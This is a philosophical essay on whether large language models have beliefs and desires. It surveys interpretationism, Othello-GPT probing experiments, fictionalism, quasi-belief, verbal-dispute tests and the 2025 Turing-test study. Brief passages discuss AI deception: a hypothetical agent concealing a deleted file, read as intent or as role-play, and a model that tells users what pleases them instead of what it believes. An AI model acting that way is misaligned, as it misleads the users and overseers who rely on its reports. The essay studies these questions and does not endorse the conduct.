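Donald Davidson came to interpretationism through the problem of understanding a completely unknown language. Suppose a stranger says "gavo" whenever he opens an empty folder. Perhaps "gavo" means that the folder is empty, and he believes that it is. But it could also mean that the folder is full, if he is wrong every time. What he says depends on both what he believes and what his words mean, so an interpreter has to work out the two together. She can do so only by assuming that he is mostly right and mostly consistent.

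Davidson thought charitable interpretation was necessary for ascribing beliefs to anyone. He held that people can be mistaken about something only if they are right about much else, so a creature that came out as mostly wrong or incoherent on every interpretation would have no beliefs. His view is also holistic. Nobody can believe that a report is missing without believing a good deal about what reports are and where people keep them.

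Frankish's conversation with ChatGPT 3.5 shows how much of this standard a fairly old model could satisfy. Asked where the novelist Balzac was married, the model said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then denied that Balzac was in Rome that day, said his bride was in Berdychiv too, and said that a reader called Sally, who wanted to see the town where her favourite author was married, should go there. Anyone who ascribed to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, along with some ordinary beliefs about weddings, could have predicted the gist of all these answers. On another trial, however, it said he was married in Paris. This inconsistency is awkward for anyone who looks for one coherent set of beliefs across trials, but much less so for someone who interprets each conversation separately.

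### McCarthy's thermostat

Interpretationism also seems too liberal about which things have mental states. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. He conceded that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, but he still thought the ascription legitimate, and instructive because the case is so simple.

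Dennett is willing to treat a thermostat as a very simple intentional system, but not to ascribe beliefs about rooms to it, because it cannot distinguish rooms and boilers from anything else its wires might connect to. At most, as Frankish reports, it believes that the something is too something, with neither the object nor the property specified. Dennett imagines giving it more ways to detect the cold and more ways to respond, such as ordering fuel, until its actions would make sense as responses to almost nothing but the temperature of a room. So the content of a belief becomes more definite as the system's abilities grow.

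Whether the thermostat counts as a believer depends on the version of interpretationism. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction from William Child between pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as a believer is enough, and supplemented interpretationism, which adds further conditions. On the pure version, thermometers might count as believers, and so would a machine that looked up every reply in a vast table. Dennett's condition that belief must explain more than the other stances do is a supplement, and it sensibly excludes the thermostat. "It turns the heating on below 19 degrees" covers everything the thermostat does, and mentioning beliefs would not improve on it. The design stance does not fully explain ChatGPT's answers about Balzac, because knowing that engineers built it to converse does not tell anyone which town it will name.

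The account of real patterns suggests that whether a model has beliefs does not depend on how clever its predictor is. Even if engineers learned to predict the model's answers from its circuits, the shorter description in terms of beliefs would still be available and correct. For the thermostat, by contrast, a description in terms of beliefs is no shorter than a description of its mechanism.

DeVita raises a different objection in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, arguing that interpretationists ascribe too much. One can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behaviour by saying that it wants to clean the flat, but he thinks this explanation does not match reality, because words like "wants" imply the psychology and brain states of living things. Chalmers's quasi-beliefs are defined to avoid this implication, but DeVita finds them hollow. He prefers neutral diagrams in which a query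 draws on a base of information and yields an output, with a number for certainty where we would speak of belief.

If people can properly apply "wants" to Rudolfo, whose insides nobody has seen, the word does not imply anything about neurons, though listeners may well infer too much from it. DeVita's substitute for belief also leaves out most of what makes beliefs useful for prediction. Predicting that an agent will search the backups requires knowing what it is trying to do as well as what it would output with 90 per cent certainty.

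### Rival interpretations

Beliefs and desires explain behaviour only in combination, so an interpreter can often change both and predict the same thing. Suppose that an agent will search the backups whenever

p × g > (1 − p) × c,

where p is how probable it thinks it is that the report is missing, g is how much it values finding a missing report, and c is how much it minds a pointless search. One interpreter sets p at 0.8, g at 1 and c at 2. Another sets p at 0.2, g at 8 and c at 1. On both interpretations the left side is twice the right, so the agent searches. If new evidence multiplies the odds that the report is missing by the same factor on each interpretation, they go on agreeing about whether it will search. Yet on the first the agent thinks that the report has probably gone, and on the second that it probably has not.

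The agent's other choices can help decide between the two interpretations. Offered an even bet that the report is missing, with nothing else at stake, the agent should accept on the first interpretation and refuse on the second. The second interpreter could add that the agent dislikes betting, but every addition makes her description longer and the pattern less impressive. If two interpretations still fit equally well, interpretationists deny that there is any further fact about which is correct. Davidson compared such cases to giving the same temperature in Fahrenheit and in Celsius.

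Frankish makes a similar claim about language models. One could say that ChatGPT believes Balzac was married in Berdychiv, or that it believes a certain sentence is good for producing acceptable replies. He suspects that both ways of ascribing beliefs would predict the same outputs, which would make them notational variants. But he argues that a chatbot has only one basic desire, because it has no needs that informing or advising anyone could meet. That desire is to play what he calls the chat game, in which a player produces replies that are cooperative by human standards.

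His argument about needs is in tension with his own standard, which is prediction. He grants that human talk on its own might fit the chat game just as well, and says we ascribe richer desires to people because their talk is connected to many other things they do. AI agents that edit files and run programs now also do much more than talk. If one of them restores a report, checks that it opens and changes the settings that led to its deletion, "it wants to make suitable conversational moves" is a poor summary of what it did.

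Another group of rival explanations appeals to role-play. An agent that conceals the fact that a file was deleted might intend to deceive the user, or might be playing a character who does. Dung and Thormann (2026) classify the accounts that explain deception as role-play, and note that researchers use "role-play" in many, possibly contradictory, ways. At least some of these accounts should predict different behavior when nothing in the context suggests a character to play, so they are not interchangeable in the way Fahrenheit and Celsius temperatures are.

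### Goldstein and Levinstein on representation and action

An interpretationist with only behaviour to go on may be unable to choose between such rivals. Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act, because nearly every theory explains belief and desire by some combination of the two. They set out five conditions for internal representation, drawn from theories of mental representation, and argue that language models meet them all.

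Their main case is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate program, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations. It was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. On informational theories such as Fred Dretske's, a state represents something only if it carries information about it, and the activations carry information about the board.

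But the probe might have worked out the board from a record of the moves in the activations. On Jerry Fodor's view, a representation must also cause what the system does. Li and colleagues altered the activations that seemed to represent a particular square, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This is good evidence that the model was using this information about the board.

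Fodor also required that representations produce behaviour in the way that ordinary reasoning does. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the model played just as well in games that began with a move the researchers had left out of its training, which memory alone cannot explain. Later work, however, suggested that the model chooses moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few principles, so it may not reason in a very familiar way.

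Structural theories require the relations among representations to mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples that paired the names of reds with the numbers computers use for those colours, and it could then pair the names of blues with the right numbers. It had apparently learned from text how the colours relate to one another.

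Finally, teleosemantic theories require that some process of selection gave the state its function. A toad's brain has states that respond to small, dark, moving things because toads with such states caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein think that training gives a model's states functions in the same way, by keeping the weights that reduce errors. One could object that training selects for predicting text, so the states represent only text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world can be a means of predicting text, as it clearly is in Othello, where the legal moves depend on what is on the board.

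These conditions can be met to different degrees. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of them to some extent, which raises the problem of grain again. They also report failures, such as when a model learns "A is B" but cannot then produce "B is A". A representation that works in only one direction is less available to the rest of the system than a belief ordinarily is.

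Goldstein and Levinstein are more doubtful that AI models have dispositions to act. Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire together, as dispositions to act in ways that would satisfy the agent's desires if its beliefs were true. Agents that write software offer the best evidence that models have such dispositions, because they break a task into parts, test their work and try something else when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein still have several reservations: users set the agents' goals, many agents carry nothing over from one session to the next, and the agents' behaviour may come from a mix of training and instructions with no clear order of priority.

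The first two reservations are not very strong. If a desire guides action in the right way, its origin matters little. An accountant's goals at work, for example, come mostly from her employer. A belief that lasts one session can still guide action during that session, just as a waiter's belief about who ordered the soup guides him for the hour it lasts.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They mention two replies. Each session may produce a separate agent with its own aims, or the model may have a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it does not believe. Only the second reply leads us to expect a stable internal representation of the facts behind the shifting answers.

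An experiment in the forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* tests whether models meet the clause about action in Stalnaker's definition. Models report consistent preferences when they have to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives. The experimenters gave models the chance to bring about the outcomes they said they preferred by producing better work. The quality of the work changed when models were urged to try hard, told to play a role or shown signs that a task was harmful, but not when better work would bring about a preferred outcome. By Stalnaker's definition, then, what a model says it prefers is poor evidence of what it desires. But the result fits quite well with a desire to do as the user asks, so it is not evidence that models lack desires.

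Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise the main objection to looking inside a model at all. They think methods that match internal features to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that researchers should ground such claims in behaviour. The objection is right about the probe on its own, since a pattern in the activations need not be a belief. It has less force against the Othello experiment as a whole, which also changed the activations and checked what the model did next. Goldstein and Levinstein would agree that even this is not enough for belief, and they leave the question open.

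### Cappelen and Dever's argument from observation

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that all this theory comes in at the wrong end. People find out what others believe without examining their brains or defining belief, and Cappelen and Dever propose to treat ChatGPT in the same way:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. It also makes suggestions and corrects its mistakes.
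2. Such abilities go together with other mental states. Whatever reliably answers questions on a subject knows about the subject, and whatever knows something believes it. Answering is an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals. Whatever can choose actions to reach its goals can reason.
3. Therefore ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals, and it reasons.

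Cappelen and Dever deny that they are functionalists, though their view may sound like a crude functionalism. They treat the behaviour as evidence of mental states, not as what mental states are, so they are not troubled by Block's nation or Searle's room. Similarly, if we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the bare possibility of an innocent explanation does not change our minds. A critic has to name a feature and show that minds need it and that language models lack it, as any proper argument from difference must.

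Cappelen and Dever support the first premise by claiming that people are extremely good at detecting minds. They would put our accuracy well above 99 per cent. Hardly anyone believes that a refrigerator thinks or that a neighbour is a machine. The early chatbot ELIZA, which gave canned replies, fooled people only briefly.

The main objection is that this record comes from easy cases. Until recently, nearly everything that could hold a long and sensible conversation was a human being, so anyone who assumed that fluent conversation came from a mind would almost always have been right. That record cannot settle whether language models are an exception, and the same limit applies to Philo's principle about things that people have always observed together. Cappelen and Dever notice this difficulty and reply that we don't seem to rely on any particular kind of body, since we readily ascribe minds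 to strange creatures in fiction. But in fiction the author decides who has a mind, so our success there doesn't show that we ascribe minds accurately.

Critics can also use the second premise in reverse, since the more closely mental states are connected, the more the lack of one counts against having the others. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, ChatGPT does not, strictly speaking, answer questions.

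Cappelen and Dever would say it is far more obvious that ChatGPT answers questions than that any theory of intention is true. ChatGPT does obviously answer in the sense that a railway website answers someone who asks for the next train to Leeds. But the links to knowledge, belief and intention are plausible for a richer sense of answering, in which the answerer grasps the question and means what it says. A correct reply alone doesn't show that ChatGPT answers in this richer sense.

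## Whether the dispute is about facts or about words

A railway website answers a passenger's question in a thinner sense than a friend does. If "believes" also has a thin and a rich sense, two people could agree about everything a language model does and still disagree about whether it believes anything, because they mean different things by the word. To tell whether a dispute is only about the word, we need to know how a word that people learned from one another can apply to something very unlike them.

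### Speaking of God in human words

Medieval philosophers set out the main options when they asked how human words apply to God. A word is univocal when it has the same sense in two uses, as "animal" does in "a man is an animal" and "an ox is an animal". It is equivocal when the senses are unrelated, as with the bank of a river and the bank that lends money. It is analogical when the senses differ but are connected. In the thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas gives the example of "healthy". An animal is healthy in the main sense, medicine is healthy because it causes health, and urine is healthy because it is a sign of health.

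Moses Maimonides argued in the *Guide of the Perplexed* (about 1190) that words such as "knowledge" and "power" are purely equivocal when people use them of both God and themselves. A mustard seed and the sphere of the stars differ enormously in size, but "three-dimensional" means the same thing for both. He held that God's knowledge differs from human knowledge in kind, not just in amount, so no definition covers both. Maimonides still accepted two uses of such words. They can rule something out, so that "God knows" means that God is not ignorant, or they can describe what God does. People call God merciful because he provides for living things as a tender parent would, though no feeling moves him.

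"The model intends to restore the file" might mean only that the model is acting as a person with that intention would, and imply nothing about the causes of its actions. But people also use "intends" to predict. An engineer who says this expects the model to try another backup if the first one is damaged. That the model has acted like such a person so far gives her no reason to expect this, unless something about the model makes the likeness continue.

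Aquinas objected that if words applied to both God and creatures were purely equivocal, nobody could prove anything about God from facts about creatures, because the terms would change meaning partway through every proof. A similar objection applies to machines. People who believe a file is missing usually stop trying to open it. If "believes" had a wholly unrelated sense for models, this would be no reason to expect a model that "believes" the file is missing to stop too. Such expectations are often correct, so it is hard to accept that the word is purely equivocal.

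Analogy is more promising, but it doesn't settle much by itself. Medicine is called healthy even though it has no health of its own. A model's "belief" that Paris is the capital of France could likewise be called a belief only because it is an effect of the beliefs of the people who wrote the training text. Aquinas thought "wise" applied to God differently, because he held that God really is wise. He distinguished the perfection the word signifies from the way creatures have it. Someone who thinks models really believe things needs a similar distinction between what belief is and how humans happen to have it.

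### Resemblance, decision and discovery

Philosophers discussing machines often cite two remarks from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In section 281 he writes that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it has sensations, sees, or is conscious. In section 360 he considers the protest that a machine surely cannot think, and asks whether this is an empirical statement. He answers that it is not, because we say only of a human being and what is like one that it thinks, though he adds that we also say it of dolls and no doubt of spirits.

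The dolls and spirits make this hard to read as a ban on thinking machines, since a doll looks like a person but does nothing, and spirits in stories act without a body. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, notes that section 281 leaves open what "resembles" means, and he gives arguments for and against extending the word "conscious" to a system without a body. The argument against is that people learned the word among other embodied people in a shared world, and the argument for is that people in every culture have talked about ghosts, angels and gods. He hopes that society will eventually reach an informed consensus, based on people's experience of living with such systems and on research into how they work.

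Wittgenstein's remarks are more helpful for deciding which thing to ascribe thought to. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker used section 281 of the *Philosophical Investigations* to argue that it makes no sense to say that a brain decides or believes, because only a whole creature behaves like a human being. By the same reasoning, an agent that opens folders and answers questions is a better candidate than a file of weights, which does nothing on its own.

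Hilary Putnam thought that the facts might not settle whether a robot is conscious. In *Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?* (1964) he imagined a robot called Oscar whose internal states relate to one another and to his behaviour just as a human being's psychological states do. Putnam argued that whether Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision", namely whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community. He did not think this decision was arbitrary. He favoured including robots, and compared discriminating against them for having hard bodies to discriminating against people for their skin colour.

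Putnam's argument depends on his stipulating all the psychological facts about Oscar that someone might otherwise want to investigate. Nobody can stipulate such facts about an actual language model. Researchers had to find out, for example, whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board. Some philosophers would also reject Putnam's claim about consciousness, because they regard consciousness as a further fact that no decision could alter. The claim is easier to accept about belief, at least for people who think that belief consists in the kinds of relations that Oscar's states have.

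In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Carrie Figdor treats the question as more a matter of discovery. Biologists write that fruit flies decide and that neurons prefer some stimuli to others. Some philosophers call this nonsense, and others call it metaphor or a technical usage. Figdor defends literalism, the view that such words mean the same thing in these cases as when we apply them to people. Her main evidence is that scientists successfully use the same mathematical models for people and for these other cases.

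One example is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain how people choose between two options under uncertainty. Let x be the balance of evidence so far. It starts at zero and changes according to

dx = v dt + s dW,

where v is the average rate at which evidence favours the better option, dW is random noise and s is the size of the noise. The subject picks the better option if x reaches a, and the worse one if x reaches −a. It follows that

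probability of picking the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²)),

average time to choose = (a/v) tanh(av/s²).

When v is small, choices are slow and often wrong. A more cautious subject, with a larger a, takes longer but makes fewer mistakes. In 2014 Shamik DasGupta and colleagues trained fruit flies to avoid an odour and then had them choose between two strengths of it. When the strengths were similar, the flies took longer and made more mistakes, as the model predicts. If this is what deciding is in humans, then flies seem to decide too.

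A shared equation does not always justify applying the same word to both things. A pendulum and an electrical circuit can obey the same equation, and both oscillate, but only the pendulum swings. "Decides" could be like "oscillates", which applies wherever the pattern occurs, or like "swings", which applies only where the pattern is produced in a particular way. Figdor has to show that it is like "oscillates". Belief raises a prior difficulty, because no mathematical model of human belief is as well established as this model of simple choices. Literalism therefore doesn't yet settle whether language models believe things, but it does explain how scientific results could help answer the question.

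### Shanahan's advice about usage

Many people who say "the model believes" would say they mean less than that. Their positions are deflationary, meaning that when they ascribe a mental state to a machine they claim less than they seem to, because the use is stipulated, pretended or a matter of verbal choice. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) sorts views about language models by whether the models have mental states and whether it is appropriate for users to attribute such states to them. People who regard the models as "mindless machines" deny both. Those who regard them as "mere roleplayers" deny that they have mental states but accept the attributions as a useful device. Those who see them as "minimal cognitive agents" accept both, at least for beliefs, desires and intentions. Shanahan and Chalmers don't fit neatly into any of these groups, because they avoid answering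 whether the models have mental states.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it is Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple chatbot, which gives the same answer. Bob understands that Alice is asking him a question and has some idea of what she wants to find out, and he could look at a map or argue the point with her. BOT consists of a language model that predicts likely text and software that lays out the conversation. Shanahan argues that knowing which word is likely to come next is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone can know that "little" often follows "Twinkle, twinkle", for example, but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

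The nursery rhyme shows that it is possible to know words without knowing about the world. But a model that predicts "Burundi" may still represent some geography, just as Othello-GPT represented the board when it predicted moves.

A footnote explains that to ask whether something "really" has beliefs is to ask whether we would still want to use the word after learning more about the thing. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan likewise says that the claim that models do not literally have beliefs is shorthand for a claim about usage, namely that "belief" is not always appropriate for what a model says, even where it would be appropriate if a person said the same. He thinks the word fits best when somebody wonders whether a pot is full, goes to look, and then changes what she does and says. So by 2024 he urged less caution about systems that can see and act, though in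 2022 he had urged as much caution about robots that use language models as about chatbots.

By this standard, some current agents come quite close to the cases in which we ordinarily use the word. An agent that raises the question of whether a report is in a folder can list the folder's contents, tell the user that the report isn't there and start searching the backups. This differs from the everyday cases, but the agent has found something out and acted on it.

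Shanahan's advice also depends on what listeners infer. He thinks it is harmless to say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, because nobody asks the watch to get it right next time. People do ask language models to try again, and he notes that models do better on reasoning tasks when told to "think step by step". He thinks this tempts people to see models as human. But it also makes psychological words more useful for models than for watches, which counts in favour of using them.

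### Believing in a game of make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from a puzzle about language. Most theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's text is meaningless, because nobody produced it intending to communicate and the chatbot does not follow conventions as a speaker does. Yet people plainly learn things from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who defend a similar premise about meaning, also accept that people can gain knowledge from such text.

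Mallory's solution is that the text is literally meaningless but meaningful in a game of make-believe. He takes the idea from Kendall Walton, who thinks that fictions direct us to imagine things, often with real objects as props. If an actor playing Brutus attacks Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, whatever the farmer who grew the banana intended. We can also learn about the real world from some games. When someone says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine a boot and learn where a town is. Mallory thinks we treat a pocket calculator similarly when we "ask" it for a sum and trust its "answer".

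Mallory uses this theory to defend the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who invented the ELIZA program. Weizenbaum was startled when she asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and he concluded that the program had caused delusional thinking in her. Mallory replies that if she had really believed she was talking to a new form of life, she would probably have had other concerns, such as whether it was right to switch the computer off at night. He finds it more plausible that she was playing along with a fictional therapist and wanted privacy while she wrote about personal matters.

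Make-believe is a good explanation of how someone can be absorbed in a conversation with a chatbot without being deceived, but it doesn't fit everyone. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Mallory allows for such people and claims only that delusion is not the norm. Shevlin worries that companies design some companion chatbots to wear down the detachment that make-believe requires.

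Mallory's thesis is about what chatbots say. A fictionalist about belief would go further and hold that "the model believes the file is missing" is true only in a game of make-believe. Shevlin raises a difficulty for this sort of view. An actor's character sounds angry because the actor has a real intention to make him sound that way. If a language model has no real mental states, something else has to explain why predictions about its character turn out to be correct. Shevlin considers the Surrealist game of exquisite corpse, in which each player adds to a picture or story after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result can make sense although nobody planned it. He thinks this comparison suits early models, which drifted between voices, much better than current assistants, which keep a fairly stable character while they search the web and respond to new information.

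The fictionalist can point to a calculator, which gives reliable answers without an actor behind them. Successful predictions need some explanation, but a mechanism may be enough. Suppose, however, that the mechanism tracks whether a file is missing, uses this information to select commands, and updates it when the file turns up. A functionalist would say that having a belief is having a mechanism of this kind.

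Another problem for fictionalism seems to arise when an agent searches the backups overnight and nobody is there to imagine anything. Walton answers this with a children's game. If children agree that every tree stump in a wood is a bear, then a stump hidden in a thicket is a bear in their game before anyone has found it. Similarly, the agent's behaviour could make it true in the game that the agent believes the file is missing, even if nobody reads the log until the morning. But we know the stump is a bear only in the game because we know what bears are and that stumps aren't bears. People disagree about whether the agent really has beliefs, so fictionalism needs some other argument to show that it doesn't.

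The fictionalist treatment is convincing where such an argument is available. Anthropic once had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's office. Shevlin recounts that Claude said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Claude had no body, so people should treat the outfit as fiction. But its lack of a body is no reason to treat what it said about the stock as fiction too.

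### Quasi-belief

Chalmers avoids this dispute with his term "quasi-belief". He defines a system as having a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes p, according to an appropriate scheme of interpretation. He defines quasi-desire similarly. Congdon quotes him as saying that this is exactly what an interpretationist means by "belief". But the interpretationist offers a theory of belief, whereas Chalmers only stipulates what the new word means.

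The term "quasi-belief" is useful for predicting or explaining what a model does. A programmer may need to know whether a model believes it is writing code for Linux or Windows, since that affects which functions it will call. If a colleague objects that models have no beliefs, the programmer can ask what the model quasi-believes instead, and they can continue working. Chalmers thinks quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires can explain behaviour in much the same way as beliefs and desires. For example, a model that quasi-desires to be helpful and quasi-believes that a certain solution would help most will tend to give that solution.

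Critics reply that a model may act on a fact in one context and ignore it in another where no person would ignore it. Calling the state a quasi-belief suggests that it is roughly a belief, and may lead people to expect it to behave like a human belief in other ways. Chalmers answers that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behaviour, and that a model lacks quasi-beliefs on subjects where it is too inconsistent. This answers the objection to his definition, but people who use the word still have to find out how far a particular model's consistency extends.

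Another complaint is that the prefix "quasi-" can mislead readers. "Quasi-scientific" usually means "not really scientific", so when a writer says "quasi-belief" to leave open whether a model really believes something, readers may conclude that it doesn't. The definition does not support that conclusion, because it also covers people. A woman who takes an umbrella because she believes it is raining also has the quasi-belief that it is raining, so having a quasi-belief does not rule out having the belief.

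Even when people use it correctly, a term like "quasi-intention" postpones some questions. If deceiving someone requires an intention, a model with a quasi-intention to mislead is guilty at most of quasi-deception. The term does not settle whether we should blame the model as we would blame a liar.

### An undemanding sense of "belief"

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) prefer to keep the old word and clarify what they mean by it. They call their view modest inflationism, using "inflationism" for the view that at least some ascriptions of mental states to language models are accurate or appropriate.

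They begin with the fact that many people ascribe beliefs to chatbots. They treat this as evidence about the concept of belief, though other considerations could outweigh it. Biologists started similarly from the everyday use of the word "plant". It helped them identify the green plants as the group people roughly had in mind, though kelp, which people had called a plant, turned out not to belong to it.

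Modest inflationists then look for a plausible account of belief that requires relatively little. On Jerry Fodor's account, for example, believing that p means having an internal representation with the content p that causes what a belief that p would cause. Grzankowski and colleagues call this state an F-belief. They allow that human belief may involve more, such as self-awareness or emotion, but think an F-belief is still a real, simpler mental state. If a model has F-beliefs, a speaker can legitimately say that it believes things, provided she makes clear which sense she means. Grzankowski and colleagues are much more cautious about consciousness and moral agency, which seem to require more.

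F-beliefs have stricter requirements than quasi-beliefs. The imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a vast table could have quasi-beliefs, but it would have no F-beliefs if the table listed replies without any representation of Burundi that several of them drew on. Modest inflationism therefore makes a claim about the model's internals that researchers could show to be false.

Grzankowski and colleagues consider the objection that their view is trivial. If "believes" just means "meets Fodor's conditions", then whatever meets those conditions believes things by definition. They answer that the conditions aren't arbitrary, because they pick out a genuine mental kind. This answer only partly succeeds. The claim that a model meets the conditions is not trivial, but someone like Galen Strawson, who thinks that belief requires consciousness, will deny that meeting them is enough for having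 a mental state. Calling the kind "genuinely mental" gives him no reason to change his mind.

Shevlin, who co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism*, compares belief to sight. Light-sensitive cells in vertebrate eyes respond to light with an electrical change in one direction, and those of many insects with a change in the opposite direction. A biologist describing vertebrate vision will include the vertebrate mechanism, but one describing animal vision in general will leave it out. Nobody concludes from this difference that insects only quasi-see. Similarly, an account of belief in general can leave out human peculiarities such as fading memories. It is still an open question whether humans and language models share a more general kind of belief that is worth studying.

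Words also differ in how much they imply about mechanism. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared asking whether computers can think to asking whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and we learn nothing about fluids from this. Psychological words vary too. Some people report having no mental images, yet they can judge accurately whether two drawings show the same object rotated. We say that they do this without mental images, rather than with images of another kind, because "mental image" implies something about how a person does the task. Shevlin thinks "belief" implies much less about this. He largely agrees that such facts about words matter little to someone studying what AI systems can do. But a user who asks whether her AI companion understands her may not be satisfied with a technical report.

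### Banning the word "believes"

Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) gives a test for whether people who disagree are only using a word differently. He illustrates verbal disputes with an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The dispute is over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once the two sides stop using the phrase, they have nothing left to disagree about.

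To test whether a dispute is merely verbal, the two sides stop using the disputed word and any others that would bring the same dispute back. They then look for a sentence in the remaining words that they still disagree about and that was part of their original dispute. If there is one, the dispute was not merely verbal. Otherwise it probably was, unless the remaining words cannot express the difference.

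We can try this on Alice and BOT. Suppose BOT has no tools and keeps no memory of past conversations. A sceptic argues, much as Shanahan did in 2022, that BOT doesn't believe Burundi is south of Rwanda, because it only models which words are likely to follow others. A defender argues that BOT has the corresponding F-belief. The two may no longer use the words "believes", "knows" or "thinks".

| Question | Sceptic | Defender | Disagreement that remains |
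|---|---|---|---|
| Will BOT still say Burundi if Alice rewords her question? | Usually | Usually | Little or none |
| Will it get related questions right, such as which border a driver heading south from Rwanda would cross? | Only where the wording resembles familiar text | Usually, even with unfamiliar wording | A factual one, which new questions can test |
| Can it look at a map to check? | No | No | None |
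| Does an internal state that represents where Burundi is help to produce all these answers? | No; likely wording is enough | Yes | A factual one about the model |
| Will people who hear "BOT believes it" expect too much of BOT? | Yes | Not if the speaker explains what she means | A factual one about listeners |

The disagreement about the internal state is the most important, because an F-belief requires such a state. Researchers could look for one, alter it so that it places Burundi to the north, and then ask BOT about borders, routes and maps. If all the answers changed to match, this would support the defender. If BOT changed only the sentence that Alice had first asked for, this would support the sceptic. The result might also be mixed. Until someone does the experiment, the two sides disagree about a fact as well as a word.

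Suppose the results favour the defender and the sceptic accepts them. The sceptic may still deny that BOT has beliefs, because it can't go and look. The defender already agreed that it can't, so they now differ only about whether the word "believes" should require that ability. Philo would call this a mere verbal controversy, but they may have good reasons to continue it. If a survey found that people who hear the word trust BOT to have checked its answers, that would be a reason to avoid the word or explain it.

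Strawson would object to ascribing beliefs to BOT for a different reason. If he could not use the word "believes", he would say that BOT is not conscious. If the defender thinks that it is, they have a real disagreement, though perhaps one that can't be put in simpler words. Chalmers allows that some concepts can't be, and calls them "bedrock". But the defender may well agree that BOT is not conscious, since F-beliefs don't require consciousness. They would then agree about BOT but disagree about what belief is. Strawson would deny that this is only a dispute about a word, but he would need to say what else depends on the answer.

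## Tests for attributing mental states and what they can show

Someone could find out by testing whether BOT answers related questions correctly, and whether anything inside it represents where Burundi is. The best-known test for a machine is the imitation game, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, long before language models. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a human and a machine, and each tries to convince her that it is the human. The machine passes if she can't reliably tell them apart.

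Turing wanted his test to replace the question "Can machines think?" But as Freire, Nahon and colleagues point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), he did not claim that being indistinguishable from a person is logically sufficient for thought. Grzankowski and colleagues take his point to be about fairness. They quote Stevan Harnad's example of a lifelong pen-pal one has never met. If the letters alone would convince us that a human pen-pal had a mind, it would be arbitrary to reject the same evidence from a machine because it is a machine.

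### The imitation game in 2025

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then chose the one she thought was human. Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose the AI system this often:

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
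|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they chose the actual human, whereas guessing would have produced an even split. It did this well only when instructed to adopt the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves out full stops, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't know much about the world. Without the persona, it won about half as often. It is hard to believe that these instructions made GPT-4.5 twice as good at thinking.

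Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style can't be the whole explanation, because in every game the model had to seem more human than a real person. This is a fair point, since a witness who wrote charming slang but ignored the questions would have lost. But the questions were not very demanding. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Those who judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something tended to be right. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI system would not be so rude.

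Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how humanlike a system is rather than how intelligent. For the same reason, it is a poor test of belief. GPT-4o's low score does not show that it has fewer beliefs than GPT-4.5. Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, might lose every game just because his jokes are strange.

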